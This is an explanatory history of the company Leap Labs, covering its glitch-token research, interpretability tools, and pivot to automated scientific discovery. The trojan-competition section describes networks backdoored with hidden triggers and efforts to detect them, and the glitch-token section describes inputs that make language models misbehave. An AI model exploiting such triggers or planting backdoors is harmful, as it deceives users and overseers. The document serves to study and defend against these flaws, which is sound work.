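# Leap Labs: from an interpretability engine to automated scientific discovery

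## Anomalous tokens and the founding of Leap Labs, to early 2023

Leap Labs (in full, Leap Laboratories) is a small AI company that Jessica Rumbelow and Jugal Patel founded in 2023. Its team works mostly in London. The founders set out to build a general tool for explaining what AI models have learned, mainly for AI safety, with scientific discovery as a secondary aim. By 2025 the company's business was scientific discovery, and in 2026 it sells Disco, a service that searches tables of data for patterns.

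Interpretability is the study of what a trained model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. The field exists because neural networks learn their rules from data instead of having people write them. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and a person can learn very little from reading those numbers. One common approach, attribution, scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, treats the input features as players on a team and divides the prediction among them using Shapley values, which come from game theory.

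Suppose a model predicts 2 tonnes of wheat for an average field, 3 tonnes with good rain alone, 2 with fertiliser alone, and 5 with both. To explain the prediction of 5 tonnes, SHAP adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Rain adds 1 tonne if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so it scores 2. Fertiliser adds nothing if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it scores 1. The scores add up to 3, the difference between 5 tonnes and the average field's 2, but they don't show that fertiliser does nothing without rain. An effect that appears only when two or more features take certain values together is called an interaction, and ordinary SHAP scores divide it among the features involved.

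The general form of SHAP only requires running the model on altered inputs, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. Methods like this, which assume little about a model's architecture or type of data, are called model-agnostic. Other methods study the internal parts of one kind of network. They can give more detail, but they may not work on a new architecture.

### Immune cells and a cheap stain

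Leap Labs traces its origin to 2019, when Rumbelow was building AI systems for pathology and began to wonder what they had learned from their training data. Disappointed by existing interpretability methods, Rumbelow started developing new ones and found that the models sometimes contained information that their maker did not have.

The best-documented case concerns immune cells. Pathologists count T cells in and around a tumour because the count helps predict patient outcomes. They identify the cells by staining a surface protein, CD3, with fluorescent antibodies. Staining for several such proteins at once takes nine hours and more than $70 in reagents per slide. Hoechst, a stain that costs pennies and takes ten minutes, binds to DNA in the nucleus rather than to surface proteins, so pathologists do not normally use it to tell these cells apart.

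Rumbelow, who then published as Jessica Cooper, trained a neural network to identify CD3 cells from Hoechst images alone. For *Lymphocyte Classification from Hoechst Stained Slides with Deep Learning* (2022), Cooper, Um and colleagues imaged thirty cancer slides with both Hoechst and antibody stains, and used the antibody images to label each cell. They trained the network on slides from lung and colon cancers and tested it on slides from kidney cancers. The test set held equal numbers of CD3 and other cells, so guessing would have scored 50%. Precision and recall were both about 80%. Simpler models using measurements such as the area and roundness of the nucleus did no better than chance.

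To find which parts of the image the network relied on, the team used Hierarchical Perturbation, an attribution method that blanks out large overlapping patches, records how much the output changes, splits the patches that matter into smaller ones and repeats. The resulting maps highlighted small areas inside the nucleus, not the cell's outer edge. This suggests that the network relied on the texture of the chromatin, the DNA and protein packed into the nucleus. Consistent with this, the network performed much worse when retrained at half the magnification, which preserves size and shape but loses fine detail. Maps of this kind show only location, so they leave open which texture the network responds to and why T cells should have it.

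The size of the effect also needs careful interpretation. *Hoechst Is All You Need* (Cooper, Um and colleagues, 2021), an earlier preprint, reported over 90% precision and recall for three proteins; the journal version covers one protein at 80%. Only about one cell in seven on these slides expressed CD3, so a classifier that errs on a fifth of each kind of cell would be wrong about more than half of the cells it flagged. That would be a problem in a clinic, but it matters much less for the claim that was important to the future company, that a network can pick up a real signal experts had not been using.

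### Prompt generation and the odd tokens

In the winter of 2022–23 Rumbelow took the same question to language models at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established mentors. The work there, with Matthew Watkins, began as an attempt to adapt feature visualisation from images to text. With an image classifier, a researcher can start from random pixels and use gradient descent to adjust them in small steps that raise the network's score for "goldfish". The result is a picture of whatever the network has come to associate with the label. If it shows only water, the network has learned to detect water instead of goldfish and needs better training data.

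Text is hard to adjust in small steps because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. But the model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2) that marks a point in space, and points can move smoothly. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, therefore ran the search on embeddings. Rumbelow explained in the comments that the search starts from sensible points, such as the centres of clusters of tokens, and holds every embedding at length 1. It then moves the embeddings to raise the probability of a chosen output, with a penalty for straying from the nearest real token. Without the penalty, the search would tend to end in the empty space between tokens, at points that don't correspond to any text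 a person could type.

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed using the method to draw out what a model has learned, find inputs that make it misbehave, and automate the search for good prompts. They called it model-agnostic, which is fair with respect to architecture, but the method needs a model's embeddings and gradients, and OpenAI had not released those for GPT-3.

Prompt generation works only if related tokens lie near each other. While examining this, the two researchers applied k-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each around a central point called a centroid. Most of the groups made sense, but when the researchers looked up the token nearest each centroid to see what the group was about, the same few unrelated strings kept appearing over many runs: " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".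 They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest embeddings. They then found that in two of the models the tokens were close to the centroid of the entire vocabulary of 50,257. In GPT-J, an open model that shares GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from that centroid, compared with an average of about 1.0.

A web search for the strings turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat them. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". They then tested an instruction-following version of GPT-3 at temperature 0. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so it should give the same answer every time, but with these tokens it often didn't. One prompt produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Another token led the model to spell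 out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Other answers were evasions ("I can't hear you") or insults.

To find the rest of these anomalous tokens, now usually called glitch tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins put all 50,257 tokens through the repetition test. A few thousand failed. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which cut the number to 374, and then sorted the remainder by hand. About 241 were "merely confused", such as the fragment "bsite", which came back as "website". The other 133 or so were "truly weird". Rumbelow and Watkins admitted the line between the groups was fuzzy.

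In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) showed three models a few examples of a string being repeated and then gave them a new string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all of 100 English words and all of 100 nonsense strings. A tokeniser breaks a nonsense string into short, common tokens, which the model copies without trouble, so unfamiliar text alone cannot explain the failures. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the 85, and its anomalous tokens lay unusually far from the centroid. Closeness to the centroid, the clue that had led to the discovery, was therefore not a general feature of anomalous tokens, even among models with the same vocabulary.

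### Why the tokens misbehave

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation. Developers build a language model's vocabulary from one body of text, then train the model on another. GPT-2's vocabulary came from scraped web pages, and many of the anomalous tokens appear to be fragments of text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. If OpenAI then left such pages out of the training text, those tokens would have stayed in the vocabulary, but the model would have had almost no examples to learn them from. Their embeddings might have stayed close to their random initial values. The changing answers at temperature 0 were harder to explain. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

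The main part of this explanation has held up well. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched two dozen models for tokens whose embeddings showed signs of too little training, then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as severely under-trained. For OLMo, whose training data is open, they could also check the cause directly, and their under-training scores tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

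Anomalous tokens come from a mismatch between a vocabulary and a training set, not from the string itself. The most persuasive evidence is a comparison between models that share a vocabulary. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary and trained the model on the same dataset, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 bad tokens among the 993 they tested. OLMo reused that vocabulary with different training data and had 178. Land and Bartolo's test is strict, and tokens it doesn't flag can still cause errors. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, probably for the same reason.

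OpenAI seems to have patched ChatGPT within days of the original post, but new models keep arriving with new anomalous tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists some 6,000 candidates in one small Qwen model, nearly 4% of its vocabulary, though candidates of this sort can turn out to be harmless: the lowest-scoring ones in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were blank reserved entries. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of the problem in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also found a repair that leaves the model alone. Before the text reaches the model, their program replaces each bad token with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same thing. Across ten models this fixed 85% of the failures on average, without breaking any normal tokens. The text and the model stay the same, only the tokens change, and most of the trouble disappears, which is hard to explain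 unless the tokens were at fault. (Their definition is a broad one. A token counts as faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its letters, which takes in 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, so their totals don't compare with Land and Bartolo's.)

Other researchers found uses for the tokens almost immediately. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reported that a base model and the instruction-following model made from it go wrong in similar ways on these tokens, and used this to work out which of OpenAI's products came from which base model. People worried about AI safety had a more general interest in the tokens. A later review underneath Rumbelow and Watkins's post said the episode demonstrated how alien a seemingly human-like system can become on inputs unlike its training data, which is where many of the feared failures would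 occur.

### The founding announcement

While the SERI MATS work was still recent, Rumbelow mentioned in a comment the idea of continuing it after the programme and said this would need a couple of cofounders. The company's announcement appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023, and a SERI MATS notice dated 8 April links to it. In the announcement, Leap Labs promised a "universal interpretability engine". Users would put in a model, ideally with its training data or a representative part of it, and get back understandable explanations of what the model "knows".

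The plan included two research principles. The first was that methods should give the same result whatever the random starting point, and should assume little about architecture or data, so that they would still work on next year's models. The second was that every setting in a method needs a theoretical reason. The founders thought it was worse than useless to adjust a method until its output looked sensible to a human, which is tempting in interpretability because researchers seldom have the right answer to check against.

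The announcement then set out five aims:

1. Grow interpretability and AI safety in the real world, through a for-profit company that would expand quickly and create jobs for alignment researchers.
2. Slow down potentially dangerous "broad domain" systems, by exposing their failures in public and pressing for caution.
3. Speed up potentially transformative "narrow domain" systems. Scientific progress was "an important side quest", and interpretability would make the patterns that models find in huge datasets legible to scientists.
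4. Use the coming regulation, so that audits of powerful models would rest on sound interpretability work and make the models safer.
5. Make interpretability a standard part of AI development, and eventually put a safety-focused system in the pipeline of every leading AI lab.

The announcement describes a company incorporated in the US, although Leap Labs's own page shows the team in a London office.

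Leap Labs' first recorded funding was philanthropic. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that had also supported SERI MATS, gave $195,000 for one year. In the fund's payout report, *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), the evaluator Matthew Gray attributed the decision mainly to the strength of the work on anomalous tokens, and added that trends in AI development called for model-agnostic methods. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page on the same grant, *Jessica Rumbelow*, dates it to 14 April 2023 and mentions a plan to fund long-term research through commercial applications. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a further $230,000, primarily on the advice of an outside technical adviser. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant is slightly odd because the tokens, though a fine discovery, came from close inspection of one family of language models, while the company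 wanted money to build something that would work on any model.

Readers on LessWrong immediately asked how a for-profit company with a safety mission would make money. Leap Labs answered that it would probably sell access to the engine, with free or cheap access for selected researchers, or else give the software away and charge for a hosted version. Readers also asked whether the founders had considered becoming a public benefit corporation, a legal form that protects a company's mission alongside its shareholders' interests, and the founders said they were looking into it.

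Another reader worried that the research principles could justify work that looked like safety research but made AI more capable, and asked what processes would prevent this. Rumbelow accepted the risk but judged it smaller than the benefit, arguing that understanding a model mostly leads to repairs of that one model, such as retraining a biased model on more varied data, and seldom to a technique that improves all models of its kind. Rumbelow named no process, but said the question was still on their mind and invited more input.

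The third aim drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter who liked much of the plan saw no safety reason for speeding up science and called it "possible safety washing", but conceded that the same charge would fit much alignment research, including their own. The commenter argued that basic insights help capabilities as well as safety, and that the effects could be very good or very bad. They also knew of hardly any case where interpreting a deep network had taught anyone something useful about the world.

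Rumbelow replied to the first point that the company wanted to use interpretability for discovery with narrow systems only, and was not going to build state-of-the-art general ones. In response to the second, Rumbelow gave examples, including the immune-cell paper and DeepMind's work in pure mathematics, and described deep learning models as lenses for looking at data that people could not otherwise make sense of. Asked whether narrow systems of this kind were a worry, the commenter said they were not, but that methods that worked on them "maybe" were. The commenter then mostly withdrew the objection, having mistaken the third aim for a claim about existential safety. The worry about methods got no reply, and a promise to stick to narrow systems doesn't really address it, since model-agnostic methods are designed to carry over to other models.

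## Interpretability tools and the change of purpose, 2023 to mid-2025

Leap Labs had promised a universal engine, but its first product, a Python package called the Leap Interpretability Engine, worked only on image classifiers. The user passed in a model, a list of its classes, and a key from the company's web app. The main result was a "prototype" for each class, an artificial image that the model rated as a very strong example of that class. The engine also listed which other classes shared features with the prototype, and it could mark the parts of a real image that the model was using.

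Leap Labs gave the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides. If the prototype for "malignant" showed laboratory markings instead of cells, the developer would know the model had learned the wrong feature. A test set might never reveal this, because it can only expose failures that it includes examples of. In a talk for the developer meetup AI Tinkerers, the company stressed that its method needed only the model, not test data or the original training data.

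### Prototype Generation

The method behind the engine is a form of feature visualisation, the technique that Rumbelow and Watkins had tried to adapt to text. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, start from random pixels and first adjust them until the network rates every class about equally likely, so that the starting image favours none of them. Then, over 512 small steps, they change the pixels to minimise

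−h(x) + w·H(x)

where h(x) is the network's raw score for the chosen class (its logit), H(x) is a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, and w sets how much the penalty counts. Without constraints, a search like this tends to end at an image that gets a huge score but shows nothing a person would recognise. The penalty suppresses fine-grained noise. At each step the program also enlarges or shrinks, shifts and rotates the image at random, so a pattern that works only in one exact position does little for the score.

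With enough smoothing, a picture may look convincing because of the researchers' choices rather than anything the network learned. To avoid choosing the settings by eye, Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 combinations of scaling, rotation and shift on the goldfish class. They kept the one whose prototype produced activity inside the network most like that produced by real goldfish photographs.

They took this measure from critics of feature visualisation. Earlier in 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had reported that such images activate different neurons than natural photographs of the same class do, which makes them doubtful evidence of how a network handles photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether their prototypes did better, using 11 random classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs at each layer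 and checked whether the prototype was closer to that average than single photographs typically are. They measured closeness by L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between activations, and by Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

| | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where the prototype was closer, by L1 distance | 55 of 67 | 150 of 223 |
| Layers where the prototype was closer, by Spearman correlation | 38 of 67 | 147 of 224 |
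| Mean Spearman correlation, prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Mean Spearman correlation, photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean Spearman correlation, photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes were better than the images an older method produced. On ResNet-18, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.61 for a mosquito net, from 0.22 to 0.53 for an Alaskan malamute, and from 0.31 to 0.54 for a flute.

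It's less clear that this makes them trustworthy. Tagade and Rumbelow chose their settings to maximise Spearman correlation and then reported results on the same measure, although they used different classes and the L1 results offer some reassurance. Photographs of the wrong class score about 0.4, and the raw values for all the groups stay close together until the last layers, so over most of the network the measure barely distinguishes a flute from anything else. Closeness to an average is also a slightly odd test of naturalness, because a composite of many faces is closer to the average face than any real face is. Geirhos and colleagues had also shown that someone can manipulate a network's visualisations without changing its decisions, and Tagade and Rumbelow left that problem open.

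Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether prototypes could help people predict a model's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while its prototype for "mortarboard" showed much less of a face. From this they predicted that the network would do worse on dark-skinned people in gowns, and that it would mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was visible. They then checked these predictions on new pictures from the internet. Accuracy on gowns was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability the network gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when a face was visible.

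The mortarboard result is more convincing than the gown result. The gown comparison used 50 images per group, and a 12.5-point gap between groups that small could easily be chance. A score of 72.5% also isn't possible on 50 images. It would be 29 out of 40, which makes the evidence slightly weaker. But lighter-skinned people were over-represented in the training images, so the prototype reflected a real imbalance in the data.

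The settings were still troublesome in the product. The right noise penalty depended on the model's architecture in a way the company found hard to predict. The engine's documentation told users to lower the penalty if their prototypes came out blurry and raise it if they came out noisy, and compared this to focusing binoculars. This was very close to the tuning by eye that the founders had condemned a few months earlier.

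### The trojan competition

An outside test came at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the network used in the competition, which contained trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer chosen in advance. A smiley-face patch made the network label almost any picture a bullfrog, and a fork in the scene made it answer "cicada" about a third of the time. Because the organisers knew the triggers, they could check whether an interpretation was right, which is seldom possible with a model's natural flaws.

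For the main challenge, entrants supplied ten images or captions for each of 12 trojans, and 100 human judges tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would score 12.5%, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun and colleagues beat Leap Labs and set a new record with an image generator they had trained to produce trigger patches.

A second challenge was to name four secret triggers using any method. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly named the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed "Christmas tree" for the potted plant. Two of the other four entries named all four triggers. The guess was close, but the potted plant was the most reliable of the secret triggers, fooling the network 40% of the time, compared with about 18% for the chair.

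Tagade and Rumbelow had to change the method for the entry. A network with a trojan still recognises ordinary lawn mowers, so a search that maximises the logit for "lawn mower" mostly produces lawn mowers and misses the spoon that also triggers the label. They replaced the logit with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, and they rewarded variety among the images for a class. The search still missed some trojans because it produced natural features instead. They thought that catching trojans reliably would take larger batches and careful tuning of the variety reward, which might make the method hard to use at scale.

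That is a serious limit for a safety tool, since a dangerous flaw in a capable model would probably also be a faint feature among many strong ones. However, Casper and colleagues pointed out that prototype generation assumes very little about what the image should look like, so it may suit unusual features particularly well, an advantage the competition did not measure.

### PIZZA

The company's next public tool, PIZZA, was for language models. Rumbelow (2024) announced it on LessWrong on 4 August 2024 as an open-source attribution library that works even on closed models such as ChatGPT. PIZZA changes the prompt and measures how the answer changes. A user could instead ask ChatGPT why it gave an answer, but its explanation is also generated text and may have nothing to do with the real cause.

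Suppose a model answers "apple" with a probability of 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.60 when PIZZA deletes one word from the prompt. That word scores 0.30. PIZZA then restores the word, deletes the next one, and continues to the end of the prompt. It can also swap a token for a similar one instead of deleting it, or score the change in the answer's meaning instead of its probability.

The worked example in Leap Labs' *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, the same post under another title, tests whether GPT-3.5 can track what another person knows. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John walks in, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. It answered wrongly. PIZZA gave "apple" a score of 0.36 and "Mary" 0.32, but gave only 0.09 to each token of "pencils", the only clue John has. The four tokens of "Answer in 1 word" scored 0.14, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.31. The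 team concluded that the instruction mattered more than the contents of the box, changed the instruction, and got a better answer. Their comparison works only if the four tokens' scores are added together, since "apple" had the highest single score in the prompt. One success is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because giving a model more room to answer often helps anyway.

Testing every token takes one model run per token, which is slow and expensive for a long prompt. PIZZA can instead use Hierarchical Perturbation, the coarse-to-fine method from the immune-cell study. This method takes a fraction of the runs if a tenth of the tokens determine the answer, but it can take four times as many or more if the settings are badly chosen and every token matters.

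PIZZA came closer than the image engine to the founders' idea of a model-agnostic tool, because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. It therefore gives no information about the model's internals. It uses GPT-2's tokeniser and embeddings because those of closed models are secret, and Leap Labs admitted that this substitution could hide important details. The team hoped that unusual attribution patterns might reveal hallucination, deception or messages hidden in ordinary text. In its post, it left these ideas for future work and invited others to try them. It also noted that accuracy would be hard to benchmark because nobody knows the true attributions.

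### When the purpose changed

In the opening line of the PIZZA post, Leap Labs described itself as a team that uses interpretability "to accelerate scientific discovery from data". In two earlier, undated job advertisements, *ML Researcher* and *ML Engineer*, the company had instead emphasised "safe and beneficial AI development".

Leap Labs seems never to have announced the change, so it has to be dated from the wording of web pages. A careers page archived on 3 May 2024 gave the mission as using interpretability to "fully, and safely, unlock the promise of AI". A job page archived on 8 September 2024 used the new phrase about discovery from data, and by December the investor Speedinvest's page, *Leap Labs*, listed the company as a provider of "automated data exploration tools for scientific research".

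The August 2024 post is the firmest evidence for dating the change. It shows that the change had happened by then, though it may have begun well before. An archived copy shows only that a text existed by that date, so it can't establish that the change began after May. Companies forget to update their pages, and Leap Labs still had the old "safely" wording online in September 2025, long after discovery had become its business.

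Tagade and Rumbelow had already described the idea in September 2023. They wrote that interpretability makes "knowledge discovery" possible, because if a model can do something people can't, researchers can study the model to learn which patterns it found. They also planned to try prototypes on tabular data, which the company later specialised in. Discovery had been the "side quest" from the start, and the immune-cell work that inspired the company was an example of it.

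### The reasons given for science

Rumbelow explained the reasons for the change most fully about a year later, in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Rumbelow, 2025), an essay written in May 2025 and posted on LessWrong by 1 July. The essay begins from the view that "the real promise of AI is massively accelerated scientific discovery". Rumbelow wrote that chatbots and generated video are magical, but that the prizes worth having are superhuman medicine, much longer lives and an understanding of the universe.

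Most of the essay is about why the usual ways of applying AI to science may not succeed. Its main objection is that they depend on published papers, many of which are wrong or impossible to replicate, so even a perfect summary of those papers would be unreliable. AI tools for literature review were also only 80–90% accurate at finding and summarising papers, according to Elicit, which makes one. They can miss work that is paywalled or not in English.

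Errors also multiply in systems that use language models to build knowledge graphs, which are maps of claims such as "this compound inhibits that protein". The systems then look for chains of claims that suggest a new treatment. Rumbelow put the typical error rate in extracting the names of genes, compounds and diseases at 10%. If each link is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of four links is right about 66% of the time.

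Rumbelow credited the method with a real success: BenevolentAI used a knowledge graph to find that baricitinib, an existing drug, might treat Covid, and doctors now prescribe it widely for that purpose. But Rumbelow also noted that only 6 of the 378 candidates in the graph strongly inhibited the target protein, and attributed this to extraction errors. The figure is weak support for that complaint, because a genuine inhibitor can still be weak.

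Rumbelow was most worried about systems that automate the whole process, from hypothesis to finished paper. Language models trained on flawed papers could produce new ones with subtle errors that even specialists would struggle to spot. Specialists would have the same trouble with a well-written bad paper by a human, but a human could not write thousands of them, while language models could flood preprint servers faster than anyone could check the papers.

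Rumbelow proposed going back to the data instead. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, speeds up work that laboratories could already do, but Rumbelow thought it more interesting to ask what such a model had learned that people had not. By training a network on a dataset and then interpreting the network, researchers may find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, without relying on the literature. Rumbelow acknowledged that this approach depends entirely on good data, may need a lot of it, and can be expensive because each dataset needs a newly trained model.

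It's a reasonable case for working from data, although data can have some of the same problems as the literature. Poor measurements and biased samples are among the reasons papers fail to replicate, and a network trained on the same measurements will learn from them too. The argument about language models has become outdated faster than the rest because it concerned the tools of May 2025.

Rumbelow made a similar case in an interview on the Latent Space podcast, according to Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, an AI-written summary of the recording. Rumbelow traced the company's approach to the immune-cell network and said that language models tended to hallucinate and overgeneralise when given raw scientific data, but became much more useful when they could use a specialised analysis tool. This criticism is narrower than the essay's and left room for the company to sell such tools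 to users of language models.

These reasons explain the appeal of science, but not why a company founded mainly for AI safety moved away from that goal. Rumbelow doesn't seem to have addressed this publicly.

Money may partly explain the change of purpose, though this is an inference. The founders had always planned for commercial work to pay for long-term research, but their first product was an experimental tool for image classifiers at a time when interest had moved to language models. Discovery offered a simpler sales pitch. In a 2025 startup contest run by the AI Conference, Leap Labs claimed that research teams were "losing trillions in failed experiments" because they could not fully explore their data. It planned to start with agricultural biology and materials science, partly because agricultural companies such as Bayer also have pharmaceutical divisions, which are harder to enter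 directly. At that point it reported only its "first industry pilot negotiations", so the new direction had not yet brought in much money.

### What became of the five aims

Leap Labs came to focus mainly on its third founding aim, speeding up science with narrow systems. *The Discovery Engine*, a white paper from June 2025, presents a general-purpose system for finding patterns in datasets, which was clearly the company's main product by then.

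Leap Labs first aimed to grow interpretability and safety in the real world by expanding quickly and creating jobs for alignment researchers. It did hire researchers and engineers, but its careers page listed four people, and Speedinvest gave its size as no more than ten in December 2024. The researcher job it advertised in September 2024 was in scientific discovery. Anyone who took it would still have worked on interpretability, but safety would no longer have been the main purpose.

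Leap Labs seems to have made little progress on its second aim, slowing down dangerous general systems by exposing their failures. The anomalous tokens demonstrated such failures well, but Rumbelow and Watkins found them before the company existed. The company later looked for planted flaws in a research network and released PIZZA, whose main example shows how to fix a prompt. Leap Labs does not appear to have run a public testing campaign to press any developer to be more cautious.

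The fourth aim concerned regulation. Tagade and Rumbelow cited a European "right to explanation" as one reason companies would need interpretability, but no regulator or auditor is known to have adopted the company's methods.

The fifth was to make interpretability a standard part of AI development and put a safety-focused system in every leading lab. Something like this has begun to happen, but without Leap Labs. Anthropic, for example, has its own interpretability team, which builds tools for studying what happens inside its models. Such tools need access to a model's internals, which an outside company working through an API, as Leap Labs did with PIZZA, does not have.

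## The Discovery Engine and its first tests, 2025

The Discovery Engine searches a data table for conditions under which one column, the target, behaves unusually. In *The Discovery Engine*, Leap Labs claimed that the system was hundreds of times faster than manual analysis, needed only hundreds of samples, and could fully explore the possible insights, "free of bias and assumptions". Rumbelow had been more careful in the May 2025 essay, conceding that the choice of model and the way people collect data both introduce bias.

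### From a table to a list of patterns

*Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. *Growth Cost and Transport Efficiency Tradeoffs Define Root System Optimization* (Faizi, Mehta and colleagues), a study of plant roots that used the engine, adds some details.

The engine first cleans the table automatically. It fills in missing values, removes duplicates and outliers, drops columns that nearly repeat others, rescales numbers and turns categories into yes-or-no columns. This saves a lot of work, but some of these steps are scientific decisions. An outlier, for example, may be an instrument fault or the most interesting row in the table.

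Next, the engine trains several kinds of model, from linear regression and decision trees to neural networks, and selects the one that performs best. It trains every model from scratch because a model pre-trained on other data could bring in patterns that aren't in the new dataset.

The engine then extracts patterns from the selected model. Leap Labs defines a pattern as a set of conditions on some features that implies something interesting about the target, such as a higher average, a smaller spread or better odds of belonging to some class. The engine labels a pattern a "discovery" if the available data strongly support it, and a "hypothesis" if the model has extrapolated beyond the data, for example to a combination of conditions that few or no rows contain. A discovery in this sense doesn't have to be new to science.

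Finally, the engine produces a report with effect sizes, statistical evidence and a novelty ranking for each pattern. A language model writes summaries comparing the patterns with published research. Foxabbott and colleagues say this comparison happens only after validation, while Faizi and colleagues say it comes before a final check against the data. In both accounts the patterns come from the dataset, not the literature, as Rumbelow's essay had recommended.

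None of these papers discloses how the extraction works. Foxabbott and colleagues refer to "novel techniques", and the company called its algorithms proprietary in its entry for the AI Conference startup contest. Faizi and colleagues list some ingredients: feature-importance scores, representative training examples, synthetic examples that maximise the model's output (the idea behind the company's image prototypes), and counterfactuals (the smallest changes to an input that would change the prediction). They don't explain how the engine turns these into a condition such as "between 50 and 66", or how many candidates it discards. Without these details, outsiders can't check the search that produced a pattern, though they can check the pattern itself if they have the dataset.

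That range comes from the benchmark's hepatitis C example. AST and ALP are enzymes that doctors measure in blood to check for liver damage. The engine reported that hepatitis C was especially likely in people whose AST was in the top 20% of the sample and whose ALP was between 50 and 66 units per litre. ALP in that range normally went with a lower risk. An additive score would therefore lower the estimated risk for ALP in that range whatever the AST level, and could not represent the same ALP value being a sign of higher risk when AST is high. Foxabbott and colleagues suggested that this might be an unknown interaction, since earlier research had linked ALP to hepatitis C only above 120.

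Their statistical test can't establish that, because it compares patients who meet both conditions with the whole sample. Suppose 10% of the sample has hepatitis C, but 60% of patients with high AST do. If the rate is also 60% among patients who meet both conditions, the ALP range adds nothing, yet the test can still give a tiny p-value because 60% is far above 10%. To show an interaction, the team would also need to compare these patients with other high-AST patients.

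### Five published datasets

For the benchmark, Leap Labs took five datasets from published papers, matched each paper's experimental design, and compared the engine's best model with the best one in the paper. The comparisons use different measures, including R², the share of the variation in the target that a model accounts for, and RMSE, the typical size of a model's errors, giving more weight to large errors. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

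| Task | Main measure | Original | Engine | Where the engine did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 | AUC: 0.977, against 0.990 |
| Concrete strength | RMSE (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 | Nowhere |
| Climate beliefs, 4 targets | Mean R² | 0.468 | 0.485 | Policy support: 0.44, against 0.46; sharing: 0.73, against 0.74 |
| Ozone, 15 targets | Mean R² | 0.535 | 0.653 | One target: 0.24, against 0.32 |
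| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 | AUC: 0.895, against 0.947; precision: 0.855, against 0.896 |

The ozone result is the most convincing because the engine beat the baselines on 14 of 15 targets, often by a wide margin. However, those baselines were published with the dataset as a starting point for others to improve on. The hearing-loss result is closer to a loss than a win. Accuracy rose by 0.002, which would amount to about six people even if the test had included all 2,814 participants, while AUC fell substantially. Foxabbott and colleagues call this performance "competitive" and give the AUC only in an appendix.

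The result for concrete strength is hard to believe. Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 3.26 megapascals (MPa) for their original model, and the engine supposedly cut this to 0.28 MPa. Samples of the same concrete mix often differ by more than 0.28 MPa when engineers crush them, so a model that knows only the recipe and age of the concrete should not be able to predict its strength that accurately. One possible cause is leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Foxabbott and colleagues mention general safeguards against overfitting, but they report no check for leakage on this dataset.

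The engine rescales data automatically, and Foxabbott and colleagues give no unit for the 0.28, so it may also be in standard deviations rather than MPa. If it is, and the strengths in the dataset have a standard deviation above about 12 MPa, the engine's error was larger than the original model's. This is a guess, but a spread of that size would be normal for a dataset covering many mixes and ages.

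The two concrete models also rank the inputs differently. Using SHAP, Zhang and colleagues ranked age, the ratio of water to cement, slag content and water highest. The engine's top three were the ratio of aggregate (sand and gravel) to cement, the ratio of coarse to fine aggregate, and slag. Foxabbott and colleagues found this unsurprising because they reasoned that their more accurate model must have learned patterns the other had not. But concrete keeps hardening for weeks, so the absence of age from the engine's top three is another reason to check the result. The one pattern they show for concrete is credible: it was weak when it had very little slag and a lot of aggregate relative to cement.

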